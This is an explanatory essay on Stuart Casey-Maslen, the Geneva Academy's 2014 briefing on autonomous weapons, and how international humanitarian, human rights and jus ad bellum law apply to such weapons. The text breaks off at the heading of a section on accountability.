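# Stuart Casey-Maslen and the Geneva Academy's work on autonomous weapons under international law

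## Casey-Maslen, the Geneva Academy project and who wrote what

Stuart Casey-Maslen is an international lawyer whose work covers which weapons states may own, how armies may use them in war, and what limits bind the police at other times. From 2013 to 2015 he was one of three researchers on a project about armed drones and autonomous weapons at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, a teaching and research centre set up jointly by the University of Geneva and the city's Graduate Institute. The project's main product was Academy Briefing No. 8 (the Briefing), a 27-page legal study that the Academy published in November 2014. Nathalie Weizmann, not Casey-Maslen, wrote the Briefing, with a contribution from Milena Costas Trascasas.

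The Briefing appeared just as governments were starting to argue at the UN about whether existing law can deal with autonomous weapons. Anyone who wants to know what Casey-Maslen thought, or what effect he had on that argument, has to separate his work from his colleagues'.

Casey-Maslen has a doctorate on landmines from Tilburg, a master's degree in human rights law from Essex and another in forensic ballistics from Cranfield, according to his Geneva Academy profile. He has also worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), UNICEF, the UN human rights office and Norwegian People's Aid, according to an author biography carried by the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. The biography also lists him as a former Head of Research at the Academy, without giving dates. In 2026 he is a senior researcher there and its head of scientific projects.

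He worked on other books while the project ran. The Academy's profile credits him with *The War Report 2012*, published in December 2013, *The War Report 2013*, published in the same month as the Briefing, and *Weapons under International Human Rights Law*, which it dates to July 2015. The profile mentions nothing on autonomous weapons, but its list is selective and also omits the chapters he wrote on them in 2018.

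### The weapons and the law

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Briefing uses the phrase "without a human override". Read literally, this covers fewer weapons, because it excludes those that fire by themselves but that an operator can still stop.

An ordinary armed drone is not autonomous in either sense, because a remote pilot watches through its cameras and decides when to fire. But a manufacturer can hand more and more of the pilot's work to software, and it is hard to say when the drone becomes an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *Challenges raised by increasingly autonomous technologies*, the announcement of a public panel in June 2014, called the line between the two "unclear" and said many people saw armed drones as the start of a trend towards full autonomy. This is probably why the Academy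 studied drones and autonomous weapons together.

The project applied three bodies of law. International humanitarian law governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. Its central rules on attacks are distinction (attackers may target fighters and military objectives, but never civilians as such), proportionality (an attack is prohibited if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain) and precautions (attackers must take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians). Human rights law protects individuals against the state in both peace and war. Its important rules for weapons are those on policing, under which officers may kill intentionally only as a last resort to protect life. *Jus ad bellum* governs when one state may use force against another or on its territory. The usual justifications are self-defence, authorisation by the UN Security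 Council and the consent of the state concerned.

A single drone strike can raise all of these questions. If one state kills a man on another's territory, *jus ad bellum* determines whether it could use force there at all. If the two sides are in an armed conflict and the man is a fighter in it, humanitarian law generally allows the attack, provided the harm to bystanders is not excessive. If there is no armed conflict, the policing rules apply, and the state has to show that killing him was the only way to save someone's life. A strike that satisfies one body of law can still violate another. The legal tests stay the same if the drone has no pilot, but it is no longer obvious who is supposed to apply them, or when.

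The project also covered two subjects that cut across this division, weapons reviews and accountability. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Accountability concerns who is legally responsible when a weapon causes an unlawful death.

### From the UN mandate to the Briefing

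Governments took up the issue of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. One protocol banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had begun to use them. The CCW's member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In this case nobody objected, and the process moved quickly for disarmament. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the first long report by a non-governmental organisation on the dangers of fully autonomous weapons. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on the subject to the Human Rights Council. Twenty states responded, and several, including France, Britain and the United States, wanted the CCW to deal with it. In *Report on Activities*, Mary Wareham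 (2014) counts 44 states that spoke publicly about the weapons for the first time during 2013. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, so she was not a neutral observer, but her account is detailed on dates and participants.

On 15 November 2013 the CCW's annual meeting mandated the chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, from 13 to 16 May 2014, on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The chairperson was to report back under his own responsibility, so states did not have to agree on a text. The mandate did not specify the questions, which left six months to work them out before the experts met.

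On 3 December, eighteen days after the decision, the Geneva Academy and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, opened a three-day meeting on armed drones and robots in Divonne, a French town just across the border from Geneva. Wareham lists it first in a series of expert meetings that began as soon as the CCW had decided. The meeting did follow the decision, but the hosts had probably been planning it already, since eighteen days is very little time to assemble experts for a three-day event.

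The Divonne meeting was confidential, and Costas Trascasas prepared the summary. The experts discussed human control over autonomous weapons and doubted that the weapons could comply with the law. Some favoured a ban and others restrictions.

People who doubt that present technology can comply with the law may favour either a ban or limits on use. If you think a machine will never reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, you have a reason to want a ban. If you think it cannot do so in a crowded city but could identify a warship on the open sea, limits on where the weapon may operate and what it may target will seem more sensible. A summary of a confidential discussion is not enough to attribute either position to Casey-Maslen.

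Other institutions soon held their own meetings. The US Naval War College gathered military representatives from five countries in February 2014 to discuss the legal implications, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, held a conference later that month. In March, Japan, Turkey and Poland hosted a roundtable in New York with the Stimson Center, a think tank, and at the end of that month the ICRC brought experts and 21 states together in Geneva. By the time the CCW's own expert meeting opened on 13 May, with 86 governments present, diplomats who followed the subject had had several chances to hear the legal issues explained.

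The Academy continued its project after that meeting and held the public panel with the ICRC and the Swiss foreign ministry on 24 June. The Briefing came later and cannot have been finished before 14 November, because it reports a decision the CCW took that day. The Academy's project page, *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, gives December 2015 as the completion date. It lists no publication from the project's last thirteen months, and none on drones alone, although drones come first in the project's title.

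### The credits

The project page lists the research team alphabetically as Casey-Maslen, Costas Trascasas and Weizmann, so the order does not indicate who led it. The page does not describe how the work was divided or name a project director.

The same page lists two authors for the Briefing, Costas Trascasas and Weizmann, again in alphabetical order. The Graduate Institute's library reverses the names and catalogues the work as Weizmann and Costas Trascasas (2014), *Autonomous weapon systems under international law*. The library's order better fits how the work was divided, since Weizmann was the main author and Costas Trascasas a contributor. Neither record lists Casey-Maslen as an author.

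Casey-Maslen may well still have influenced the text. Three people who work on one project for two years read and argue about each other's drafts, and a head of research, if he held that post at the time, would normally have had some say in what the Academy published. But this is a guess about how research institutes work, so it would be a mistake to quote a sentence from the Briefing as his view.

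### A part in framing the UN's questions?

He may still have helped to shape the legal questions for the CCW's expert meetings. The mandate contained almost no detail, and the dates make this possible, since the Academy co-hosted the first expert meeting after the mandate was adopted and the CCW's agenda came later. The CCW (2014) agenda for May had two sessions on law, one on humanitarian law and one on all other areas of law, with a list of questions under each. Most of these questions correspond to subjects in the Academy's description of its project.

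| Subject | Geneva Academy project | CCW agenda, May 2014 | Opening speaker at the CCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on attack | Distinction, proportionality, precautions | The same three principles | Matthew Waxman, Marco Sassòli |
| Weapons review | Duty to review autonomous weapons | Compatibility with Article 36 | Matthew Waxman |
| Accountability | Under domestic and international law | For violations of international law | Thilo Marauhn |
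| Human rights law | The law of law enforcement | Implications for human rights law in general | Christof Heyns |
| *Jus ad bellum* | Force between states | Effect on the right to use force | Nils Melzer |
| Principle of humanity and Martens clause | Not in the description | Yes | Nils Melzer |
| Status of combatants | Not in the description | Yes | No separate talk |
| Armed drones | Yes | No | None |

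(The Martens clause is a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies.)

The overlap is large, but it is limited evidence of a link to Divonne. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are the standard headings of the law on attacks, and Article 36 is the standard provision on new weapons. Any competent international lawyer would have listed most of these issues without having been there.

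Human rights law and *jus ad bellum* are the more interesting entries on the CCW agenda, because the CCW is a treaty about weapons in armed conflict and its agenda could have left both out. Heyns is an obvious other source for the human rights entry, since he had brought autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council a year earlier and gave the talk on human rights law in May. The case for the Academy's influence is a little stronger for *jus ad bellum*. Before the project began, Casey-Maslen had used the same division of the law in the title of a 2012 article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, which lists *jus ad bellum*, the law of war and human rights law as the frameworks for analysing drone strikes. The project's framework therefore looks like his approach, even if it was not his alone. But there is little evidence that the CCW agenda drew on it. The agenda does not name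 the drafter of its questions, and the French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who chaired the meeting, could have drawn on Heyns's report and the ICRC's expert meeting as easily as on the Academy's.

The programme of the May meeting also offers no evidence that Casey-Maslen helped set the agenda. The only speaker under the Academy's name was Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law, who compared autonomous weapons with other weapons from the standpoint of humanitarian law. Casey-Maslen gave none of the opening presentations on the agenda. *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*, a list compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, adds two technical speakers whom the agenda had left out, but he is not one of them. He was also not in the announced line-up for the Academy's June panel, which its director, Andrew Clapham, moderated. People can draft questions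 or advise a chairman without giving a talk, and speaker lists do not record who sat in the audience. His role therefore remains open, and a personal part in setting the agenda is still a conjecture.

The Briefing came out six months too late to affect the questions for May 2014. Delegates could read it before the second and third expert meetings, in April 2015 and April 2016, and if the project affected the later discussions, it more likely did so through the Briefing. In that case, Weizmann would deserve most of the credit.

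## When an autonomous weapon may be used in armed conflict, according to the 2014 Briefing

Weizmann argues in the Briefing that an autonomous weapon is not unlawful as such, but that armed forces must not use one until it demonstrably complies with the law. She considers compliance feasible in static, uncluttered settings and much harder among civilians.

The first part is fairly easy to defend. Apart from treaties on particular weapons, humanitarian law prohibits a weapon in all circumstances on two main grounds: it causes fighters unnecessary suffering, or its users cannot both direct it at a specific military objective and confine its effects. Neither ground applies just because a weapon has no gunner. A missile causes the same wound whether a sailor or a computer launched it, and if an enemy warship is the only vessel within fifty kilometres, even a crude sensor can find it. Schmitt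 and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, joined the debate that Human Rights Watch had started with *Losing Humanity* and also rejected the idea that autonomy alone makes a weapon unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the broader claim that the core of distinction regulates how weapons are used, not the weapons themselves. That is slightly too strong, because a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective is indiscriminate wherever there are civilians to hit, so distinction does rule out some weapons themselves.

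The second part is more demanding. No article of Additional Protocol I expressly prohibits using a weapon until its owner has proved it lawful. But attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and states must review new weapons. An army that does not know how often its weapon mistakes buses for tanks can hardly claim to have done either. Weizmann's position in 2014 therefore came close to a moratorium in cities, where nobody could show that a machine reliably told fighters from civilians, and close to permission on the open sea.

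Armed forces have mostly started by using autonomous weapons where compliance with the law is easier. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), they already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC also sees a trend towards looser limits on locations and targets, which leads towards the settings where Weizmann expected compliance to be hardest.

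### Which weapons count

All of this depends on what counts as autonomous. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive uses the ordinary test, which is whether the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention, and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Heyns used almost the same words in his 2013 report. Weizmann's phrase, "without a human override", is narrower because it excludes any weapon that an operator can still stop.

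The difference matters for Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since about 1980. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at an incoming missile while an operator watches and can veto the shot. Phalanx is autonomous under the American definition and, on a natural reading, under Heyns's, but not under Weizmann's.

Her definition keeps attention on the hard cases, but it also excludes some of the best evidence for her thesis, because decades of ship defence are the closest thing to a record of machines choosing targets in an uncluttered setting. The boundary is also questionable. A subsonic anti-ship missile covers about 300 metres a second, and Phalanx engages it within the last kilometre or two, so the operator has only a few seconds to use the veto. An operator who cannot realistically react in that time has no effective override.

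In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Sassòli (2014) calls such distinctions relative and "not very helpful", because people will always at least build and program the machine. Human involvement does come in degrees, but there is good reason to draw a line at whether anyone can stop an attack, since that has legal consequences, as the rules on precautions show. Governments had not drawn one. At the CCW's May 2014 meeting, France and the United States called it premature to formulate a definition, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

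However, states had already chosen not to ban one kind of weapon that fits the narrow definition fairly well. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans bombs and shells that scatter small explosives over a wide area, but Weizmann points to its exemption for munitions whose submunitions each detect and engage a single target. The treaty also requires that the munition contain fewer than ten submunitions, and that each weigh more than four kilograms and have electronic mechanisms to destroy or deactivate itself. Some artillery shells work this way, releasing two submunitions that nobody can call back. Each submunition scans the ground as it falls and fires if its sensors detect a vehicle of the right kind.

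The negotiators treated target detection as a safeguard, since a charge that fires only at vehicles is less likely to kill a passer-by than one that explodes wherever it lands. This modestly supports the view that autonomy is not unlawful as such, but it does not show that a sensor can tell a tank from a bus. The exemption requires only a "single target object", and the ordinary rules on attack still apply to whatever the submunition hits. The search also lasts only seconds and covers a small patch of ground, whereas the weapons that worried delegates in Geneva might search for hours.

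### Distinction

A machine can identify some lawful targets much more easily than others. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and warships nearly always qualify because of what they are, but a house or a lorry qualifies only because of how it is being used, which can change within an hour. Engineers can train software to recognise a tank by its outline. It is much harder to build software that can detect when a house has become a command post or when soldiers have stopped using it.

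People are harder still to identify as lawful targets, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A man digging beside a road may be laying a bomb or mending a pipe, and a woman with a rifle may be a guerrilla or a farmer guarding sheep. The difference lies in purpose and context. Soldiers infer these from local knowledge, often badly, and a camera does not record them.

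Even if the weapon has correctly identified an enemy soldier, the attack may be unlawful. Nobody may attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves. This problem never arises for a system that fires only at incoming missiles. It does arise for one that targets tanks, because the crew may climb out with their hands up, and it would arise constantly for one that targets infantry.

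If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must assume that he is. A similar presumption covers houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Soldiers do not have to state in advance, as a number, how confident they must be before firing. For an autonomous weapon, someone has to set that number, and the treaties do not specify one.

Some people would judge an autonomous weapon against an ordinary soldier under fire, who makes plenty of mistakes, and others against a careful commander who has time to check. The law does not demand perfection from either. But matching the average soldier cannot be enough on its own, because the rules on precautions may require a commander to choose a safer way to carry out the same attack if one is available.

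### Proportionality

Part of the proportionality test can be automated. Armies already use software to estimate how far a blast will reach and how many people it is likely to kill. The military value of an attack is harder to assess. The value of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on which units need to cross it, what the enemy can do instead and how the attack fits into the rest of the operation. Someone then has to judge whether the expected deaths are excessive compared with that value, and the two have no common unit. Weizmann therefore wants a human to make the assessment before launch.

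But the assessment can become outdated. A commander might decide at six in the morning that destroying a bridge justifies the risk to two families who live beside it. By nine, a market may have opened on the near bank, or the enemy column may have already crossed, so the bridge no longer matters. A remote pilot could see the market and call off the attack, but an autonomous weapon still circling would be acting on the approval given at six.

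The obvious remedy is to limit how long and over what area the weapon may search, so that the commander's judgement has a reasonable chance of still being correct when the weapon fires. Tight limits make the weapon more like an ordinary guided missile, which also flies for a while after the last human decision. They also remove much of its military appeal, since an army might want the weapon because it can search a large area for hours.

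The two national policies public at the time, both quoted in the report of the ICRC's March 2014 expert meeting, were of limited help here. The United States required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a decision before launch might satisfy. Britain's policy was that its weapons would always be under human control, which seems to require more than a decision someone made three hours earlier.

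### Precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the duties stay with those people when the weapon is autonomous. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and, unless circumstances do not permit, give effective warning of an attack that may affect civilians.

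Weizmann therefore does not accept technical limits as an excuse for failing to verify a target. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account. If a commander chose a weapon that could not check whether a lorry carried shells or refugees, verification was still feasible for him if he could have sent a piloted drone or waited for a scout to report. If he had no such alternative and could not verify the target to a reasonable standard, he had to refrain from attacking it.

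The override matters because attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. With a weapon that is autonomous in Weizmann's narrow sense, no person can do this after launch, and only a built-in function can stop the attack. Far more can go wrong during hours of searching than in the minute or so that an artillery shell is in the air, although gunners cannot recall a shell either and nobody thinks artillery unlawful for that reason.

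Weizmann also says that some precautions may be feasible only with autonomous weapons. Sassòli, whose article was one of her main sources, writes that people often kill to avoid being killed, whereas a robot has no survival instinct and can hold its fire until the last and most appropriate moment. It could move close to a suspected gunman and let him shoot first, which would confirm the suspicion. Sassòli also finds it more reasonable to expect compliance from an engineer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on a battlefield. He writes that he has encountered many violations by humans in war but never an atrocity by a robot, though he concedes that there were no such robots in the wars he saw.

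His argument about fear is sound but limited. Fear and exhaustion do cause unlawful killings, and a machine feels neither, but many of the hard cases under the rule of distinction have nothing to do with fear. A machine that feels no fear will still shoot a shepherd if it cannot tell him from a guerrilla. His engineer must also foresee, from the workplace, what a soldier can see for himself. If an army does acquire a weapon that waits and checks better than its soldiers can, the duty to choose the means that spare civilians could oblige a commander to use it.

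### The same machine on two roads

An invented example shows the difference between settings. An army's weapon fires at whatever its recogniser flags as a tank. The recogniser detects 99% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles. One road carries 10 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, while another carries 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles.

| Situation | Tanks flagged, on average | Civilian vehicles flagged, on average | Civilian share of flagged vehicles |
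|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tanks, 10 civilian vehicles | 9.9 | 0.1 | About 1% |
| 10 tanks, 1,000 civilian vehicles | 9.9 | 10 | About 50% |
| 10 tanks, 1,000 civilian vehicles, two independent recognisers must agree | 9.8 | 0.1 | About 1% |

The weapon is the same in the first two rows, but the difference in traffic means that it is nearly always right in the first and right only about half the time in the second. A commander therefore learns very little from a "99% accurate" rating unless he also knows what else is on the road. Rush hour can also make traffic on the first road like that on the second.

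The rule of distinction would very probably bar the attack on the busy road. A vehicle flagged there has an even chance of being civilian, and no reasonable commander could treat that as identification. On the quiet road the flag is strong evidence, but the commander would still need grounds to believe that the 1% error rate applies there. A rate measured on a test range may not hold in dust or darkness, or for an unfamiliar make of tractor.

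The proportionality rule concerns harm to civilians in the course of an attack on a military objective. It does not permit an attack on the ten civilian vehicles themselves, even if a commander whose front line was about to collapse might consider twenty deaths, two in each vehicle, acceptable for destroying ten tanks. He also cannot claim an honest mistake if he knew beforehand that there would be about ten such vehicles. The rule does apply to the people close to a real tank. The commander has to estimate how many there will be, and on a road with a thousand other vehicles he cannot say who will be alongside when the weapon fires.

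Precautions might make the attack permissible. He could wait until the traffic thins or confine the weapon to a side road that only the tanks use. He could require a second recogniser to agree, as in the last row of the table, but the figures there assume that the two make independent errors, and in practice they are likely to mistake the same vehicles for tanks. Or he could have a person check the flagged vehicles. That would be manageable, since there would be about twenty to check instead of more than a thousand, but the weapon would then no longer be autonomous.

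### Weapons reviews

A commander in the field cannot measure error rates, so the state has to measure them beforehand, in its weapons review. Article 36 applies to the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon, so a state should start the review while engineers can still change the design, and review the weapon again when it buys or substantially modifies it. Reviewers first check whether a treaty specifically bans the weapon, then whether it causes unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate by nature.

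With a rifle, reviewers can mostly stop there and leave distinction to the shooter. An autonomous weapon performs part of the shooter's task, so reviewers have to test whether it identifies targets well enough, against which backgrounds and for how long. In practice, a state would have to produce Weizmann's demonstration of compliance at this stage.

A review can approve a weapon with restrictions, because Article 36 concerns use "in some or all circumstances". It could allow use only at sea, for example, only against radars, or only for twenty minutes after launch. Such conditions turn her contrast between uncluttered and populated settings into instructions a commander can follow. In the example, reviewers might allow the recogniser only where tanks are at least as numerous as other vehicles, but someone would then have to know the mix of vehicles in the area before each launch.

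Testing is the weak point. To bring the civilian share on the busy road down to 1% with a single recogniser, the army would need one that wrongly flags only one civilian vehicle in 10,000. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would have to run about 30,000 civilian vehicles past it without a false alarm, in conditions like those of the real road. That assumes the system stays the same, but Sassòli quotes a definition under which autonomous weapons "can learn or adapt" their functioning as circumstances change. If a weapon goes on learning after its approval, the army will use a different system from the one the reviewers tested. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018) records that speakers at a 2018 SIPRI event in Geneva accepted that perfect predictability is impossible and emphasised testing and the competence of operators. That emphasis is sensible, though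 competent operators help less once nobody can intervene.

Lawyers also disagree about which states must review their weapons. Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States, Israel and India have not. Some argue that every state must carry out reviews, because a state that is bound not to use unlawful weapons has to find out which ones are unlawful. The ICRC's 2014 meeting report lists legal review among the obligations that undoubtedly govern autonomous weapons. Others argue that Article 36 of the Protocol created a new procedure that binds only the parties, and that other states' reviews are a matter of policy. Both sides can cite the United States, which has carried out reviews since the 1970s, because the practice may reflect either a belief that the law requires reviews or only a policy choice.

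Article 36 leaves even the parties a lot of freedom. It does not specify how a state must conduct a review or under whose authority, as the ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons* (2016) points out. Nor does it require a state to publish the result. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), Anderson, Reisner and Waxman oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, and Weizmann cites them for the idea that states should publish their weapons policies and share good practice. At a panel that the ICRC reported on in 2016, the Russian lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov argued that reviews were in the interest of all states, even those worried about their arms exports.

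By then some governments were proposing better national reviews as a basis for dealing with autonomous weapons in general. Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group named after the provision, welcomed more and better reviews but thought them insufficient. The secrecy of reviews is one good reason to agree. Weizmann's test requires a weapon to demonstrably comply with the law, but the present rules don't require a state to demonstrate this to anyone else.

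## Policing, force between states and legal responsibility

Outside armed conflict, a state must justify each killing by what the person was about to do. It may not kill people for belonging to a category, as an army may kill enemy soldiers. Autonomous weapons are hardest to reconcile with this part of the law, and Casey-Maslen's own writing concentrates on it. In *Pandora's box* (2012), he dealt mainly with remotely piloted drones, but he also set out the policing rules and asked who would be responsible for a drone that picked its own targets. The article's byline lists him as the Academy's Head of Research, so he held that post shortly before the project began.

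### When the police may shoot

The usual starting point is the UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials. They are not a treaty, but the General Assembly has invited governments to respect them. Under Principle 9, officers may use firearms only when milder means are not enough, and only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest or stop the escape of someone who presents such a danger. Shooting to kill has to meet a stricter test and is allowed only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

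Casey-Maslen criticises the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights for treating the two thresholds as one, a mistake he thinks several leading authors also made. The difference matters for a machine because an engineer has to decide where it aims, and if it always fires at the middle of the chest, every shot has to meet the stricter threshold.

Killing by police must be necessary, meaning that they have no other way, such as capture, to remove the threat. It must also be proportionate, which means something different in policing than in war. A police officer weighs the harm to the person he shoots against the threat that person poses. Shooting a thief who is running off with a television would be unlawful even if nothing else could stop him.

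The state must also plan its operations so that officers are less likely to have to kill. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three IRA members who they believed were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. None had a detonator. In *McCann* (1995) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to fire, but it found that the authorities had violated the right to life in how they planned and controlled the operation. A machine has no honest belief that could excuse a mistaken shot, so a court would mainly have to examine the planning.

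Finally, the state has to investigate the death well enough to identify who was responsible. With an autonomous weapon, this means examining software and test records as well as questioning witnesses.

Some national rules are looser. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed police to shoot a fleeing suspect if this was necessary to prevent escape and they had probable cause to believe he had committed a crime involving serious physical harm. A machine programmed to follow this rule would sometimes fire when Principle 9 forbids it.

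### A machine on the prison wall

The Briefing lists guarding a prison perimeter as a possible police use of an armed machine. Suppose the machine is a gun linked to cameras, and it can recognise every inmate's face and speak through a loudspeaker. At two in the morning, a prisoner starts to climb the inner fence.

The machine can establish that the prisoner is escaping, but escape alone does not justify firing. Under Principle 16, guards may use firearms to stop an escape only if the prisoner presents the kind of danger that Principle 9 describes. If his file shows a conviction for fraud, the machine should not fire. If it shows a murder committed fifteen years ago, someone has to judge how dangerous he is now, and this is the first step that needs a human.

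The next step is to try milder means. There may be an outer fence, guards with dogs, and police who could arrest the prisoner on the road. The machine can only warn and shoot. A prison that relied on it alone would have made shooting "necessary" through its own planning, and after *McCann* a court would probably count that planning against the state. If the machine gave a warning, it would then have to distinguish a man who is ignoring the warning from one who can't obey because his sleeve has caught in the razor wire.

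If the shot is likely to kill, the machine fails outright at the last step. A man climbing away with empty hands is not about to kill anyone, and he cannot be threatening a guard on the wall because the machine has replaced the guard. Brehm (2017) argues in *Defending the Boundary* that armed sentry systems in general remove a main justification for deadly force by taking security staff out of danger.

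The answer might change if the prisoner were holding a knife to a nurse's throat. But someone would then have to judge whether he was about to use it and whether talking might still work. The prison could lawfully use a machine that spots the climber, turns on the lights, warns him and calls a guard.

### Does every shot need a human?

Maya Brehm's study, Academy Briefing No. 9, takes the human rights argument much further. It came out of a new project, which the Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian and Human Rights Law* lists as hers alone. Her acknowledgements don't mention any of the three researchers from the earlier project.

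Brehm concludes that outside the conduct of hostilities a human must be continuously and actively engaged in every use of force. She relies largely on cases about older devices and human guards:

- East Germany lined its border with mines and guns that fired automatically. The European Court objected to these and to the categorical orders given to border guards, although the state had marked the forbidden zones and told people about them.
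- Turkish forces laid mines around one of their stations, and a boy who followed his sheep into the area lost a leg. The Court accepted that the mines were there to protect the station, but it found the fence and warning signs insufficient, because the minefield lay on a village's grazing land.
- In cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, neither a person's failure to obey a warning nor a suspected weapon released the authorities from judging whether deadly force was absolutely necessary.

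A comparable rule applies to prisoners of war. Brehm cites an ICRC commentary under which guards may not open fire automatically even when a prisoner crosses the camp's "death line".

None of the devices in these cases, such as mines, could tell a soldier from a shepherd, so the rulings do not settle how a court would treat a machine that could do so reliably. Brehm argues that correctly identifying a member of a dangerous group is not enough to justify killing them, because everyone has a right to life, including violent criminals. The state must also show that killing this person was necessary at that moment. She cites the legal scholars Lieblich and Benvenisti, who object that an autonomous weapon commits the state to a decision before anyone can consider the individual.

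This is persuasive for the prison wall, where nobody could have known the relevant facts in advance. But a human decision is a weak safeguard if the information is wrong. In 2005 London police shot Jean Charles de Menezes seven times at point-blank range because they had mistaken him for a suicide bomber, and a machine given the same false identification would have made the same mistake. Casey-Maslen defends the shoot-to-kill policy itself as compatible with Principle 9, since a real suicide bomber poses an imminent threat to life, but he treats the case as a warning that close surveillance does not prevent fatal mistakes.

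Brehm leaves open one possible exception. A hostage-taker may be exposed too briefly for a human sniper to react, but a machine might recognise his face and fire in time. People would still supervise the machine constantly and decide whom it could shoot, so only the timing of the shot would be left to the machine.

Brehm does not make a similar exception for weapons sold as "non-lethal". If the prison replaced its gun with pepper spray, the spray could still cause serious injury, and a machine that holds someone even briefly may be depriving him of his liberty. The state's duties depend on who the person is and what happens to him, so she wants the same kind of human control. She cites an airport case in which a database error led officials to hold a passenger until a human corrected it. Her rule seems right for spray, but excessive if it requires a guard to approve every gate that locks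 automatically.

For attacks in armed conflict, Brehm accepts human control that is continuous or at least frequent and periodic. This standard is stricter than Weizmann's, which requires a human to assess proportionality before launch. Under Brehm's standard, a commander could not approve a three-hour search and then leave it unsupervised.

The Geneva Academy presented Brehm's study at a side event for the CCW's governmental experts, together with a Harvard study on accountability. Her main argument was an odd fit for this audience, because the CCW cannot easily regulate domestic policing.

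### The right to life in wartime

In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the right to life still applies during hostilities, but that humanitarian law determines which killings are arbitrary. On a simple reading, any killing that complies with humanitarian law also complies with human rights law.

Casey-Maslen rejects this reading. He agrees with scholars who think human rights law can further limit killing in war, though perhaps less strictly than in peacetime. But he does not think human rights law makes a weapon generally unlawful if humanitarian law generally permits it. Letting human rights law decide which weapons are lawful could also weaken existing bans, because police may use tear gas and expanding bullets, which armies may not use as means or methods of warfare. His approach would support challenges to particular killings by autonomous weapons better than it would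 support a complete ban on them, though he did not draw this conclusion himself.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, addressed autonomous weapons in 2018 in General Comment 36, its authoritative but non-binding interpretation of the right to life. The Committee said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement, in war or peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other relevant international law.

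The Committee's test is close to the one Weizmann had proposed four years earlier, but it also covers development and policing. It has the same weakness as national weapons reviews, since the Committee does not specify who must show that a weapon complies, or to whom.

Shany (2025), a former member of the Committee, goes further in *Programmed to Obey*, arguing against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do. Testing could not answer this objection, because it rests on the importance of a human capacity rather than on the machines' error rate.

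### Force between states

Under *jus ad bellum*, a state that strikes targets on another state's territory without consent or Security Council authorisation must rely on self-defence, which has to be necessary and proportionate. Proportionality has a third meaning here, mainly concerning the force the state needs to stop the attack it is defending against.

Casey-Maslen sees a strong argument that even one drone strike is an armed attack on the state where it lands. He cites the 1988 killing of a Palestinian military strategist at his home in Tunis, which the Security Council condemned as aggression although it involved only nine Israeli commandos and a single target. He also argues that the threat of an isolated, limited terrorist attack does not justify a cross-border strike without consent. Under human rights law, according to General Comment 36, a state that commits aggression also violates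 the right to life of the people it kills.

A state that sends an autonomous weapon over a border has used force there, just as if it had sent a piloted drone. The legal position is less clear if a weapon fires when nobody in the government intended it to. For example, an autonomous gun on a border might misidentify a foreign patrol as raiders and kill two soldiers. The International Court of Justice has distinguished an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident", and a single malfunction would probably count as the latter. But the other government would not know that the gun had malfunctioned, and its own border guns might already have fired back.

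Many people also worry that governments will use force more readily when their own troops are safe. Casey-Maslen notes that drones make targeted killing cheap and carry little risk for the state using them, and that the United States reportedly authorised more than twice as many strikes in north-west Pakistan in 2010 as in 2009. The increase is consistent with the worry but does not prove it, because the United States might have sent aircraft or commandos if it had no drones. Autonomous weapons could make governments still more willing to use force by removing the need for remote pilots. The legal tests do not depend on how much risk the attacker runs, so they offer no special protection against this.

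### Who answers for an unlawful death

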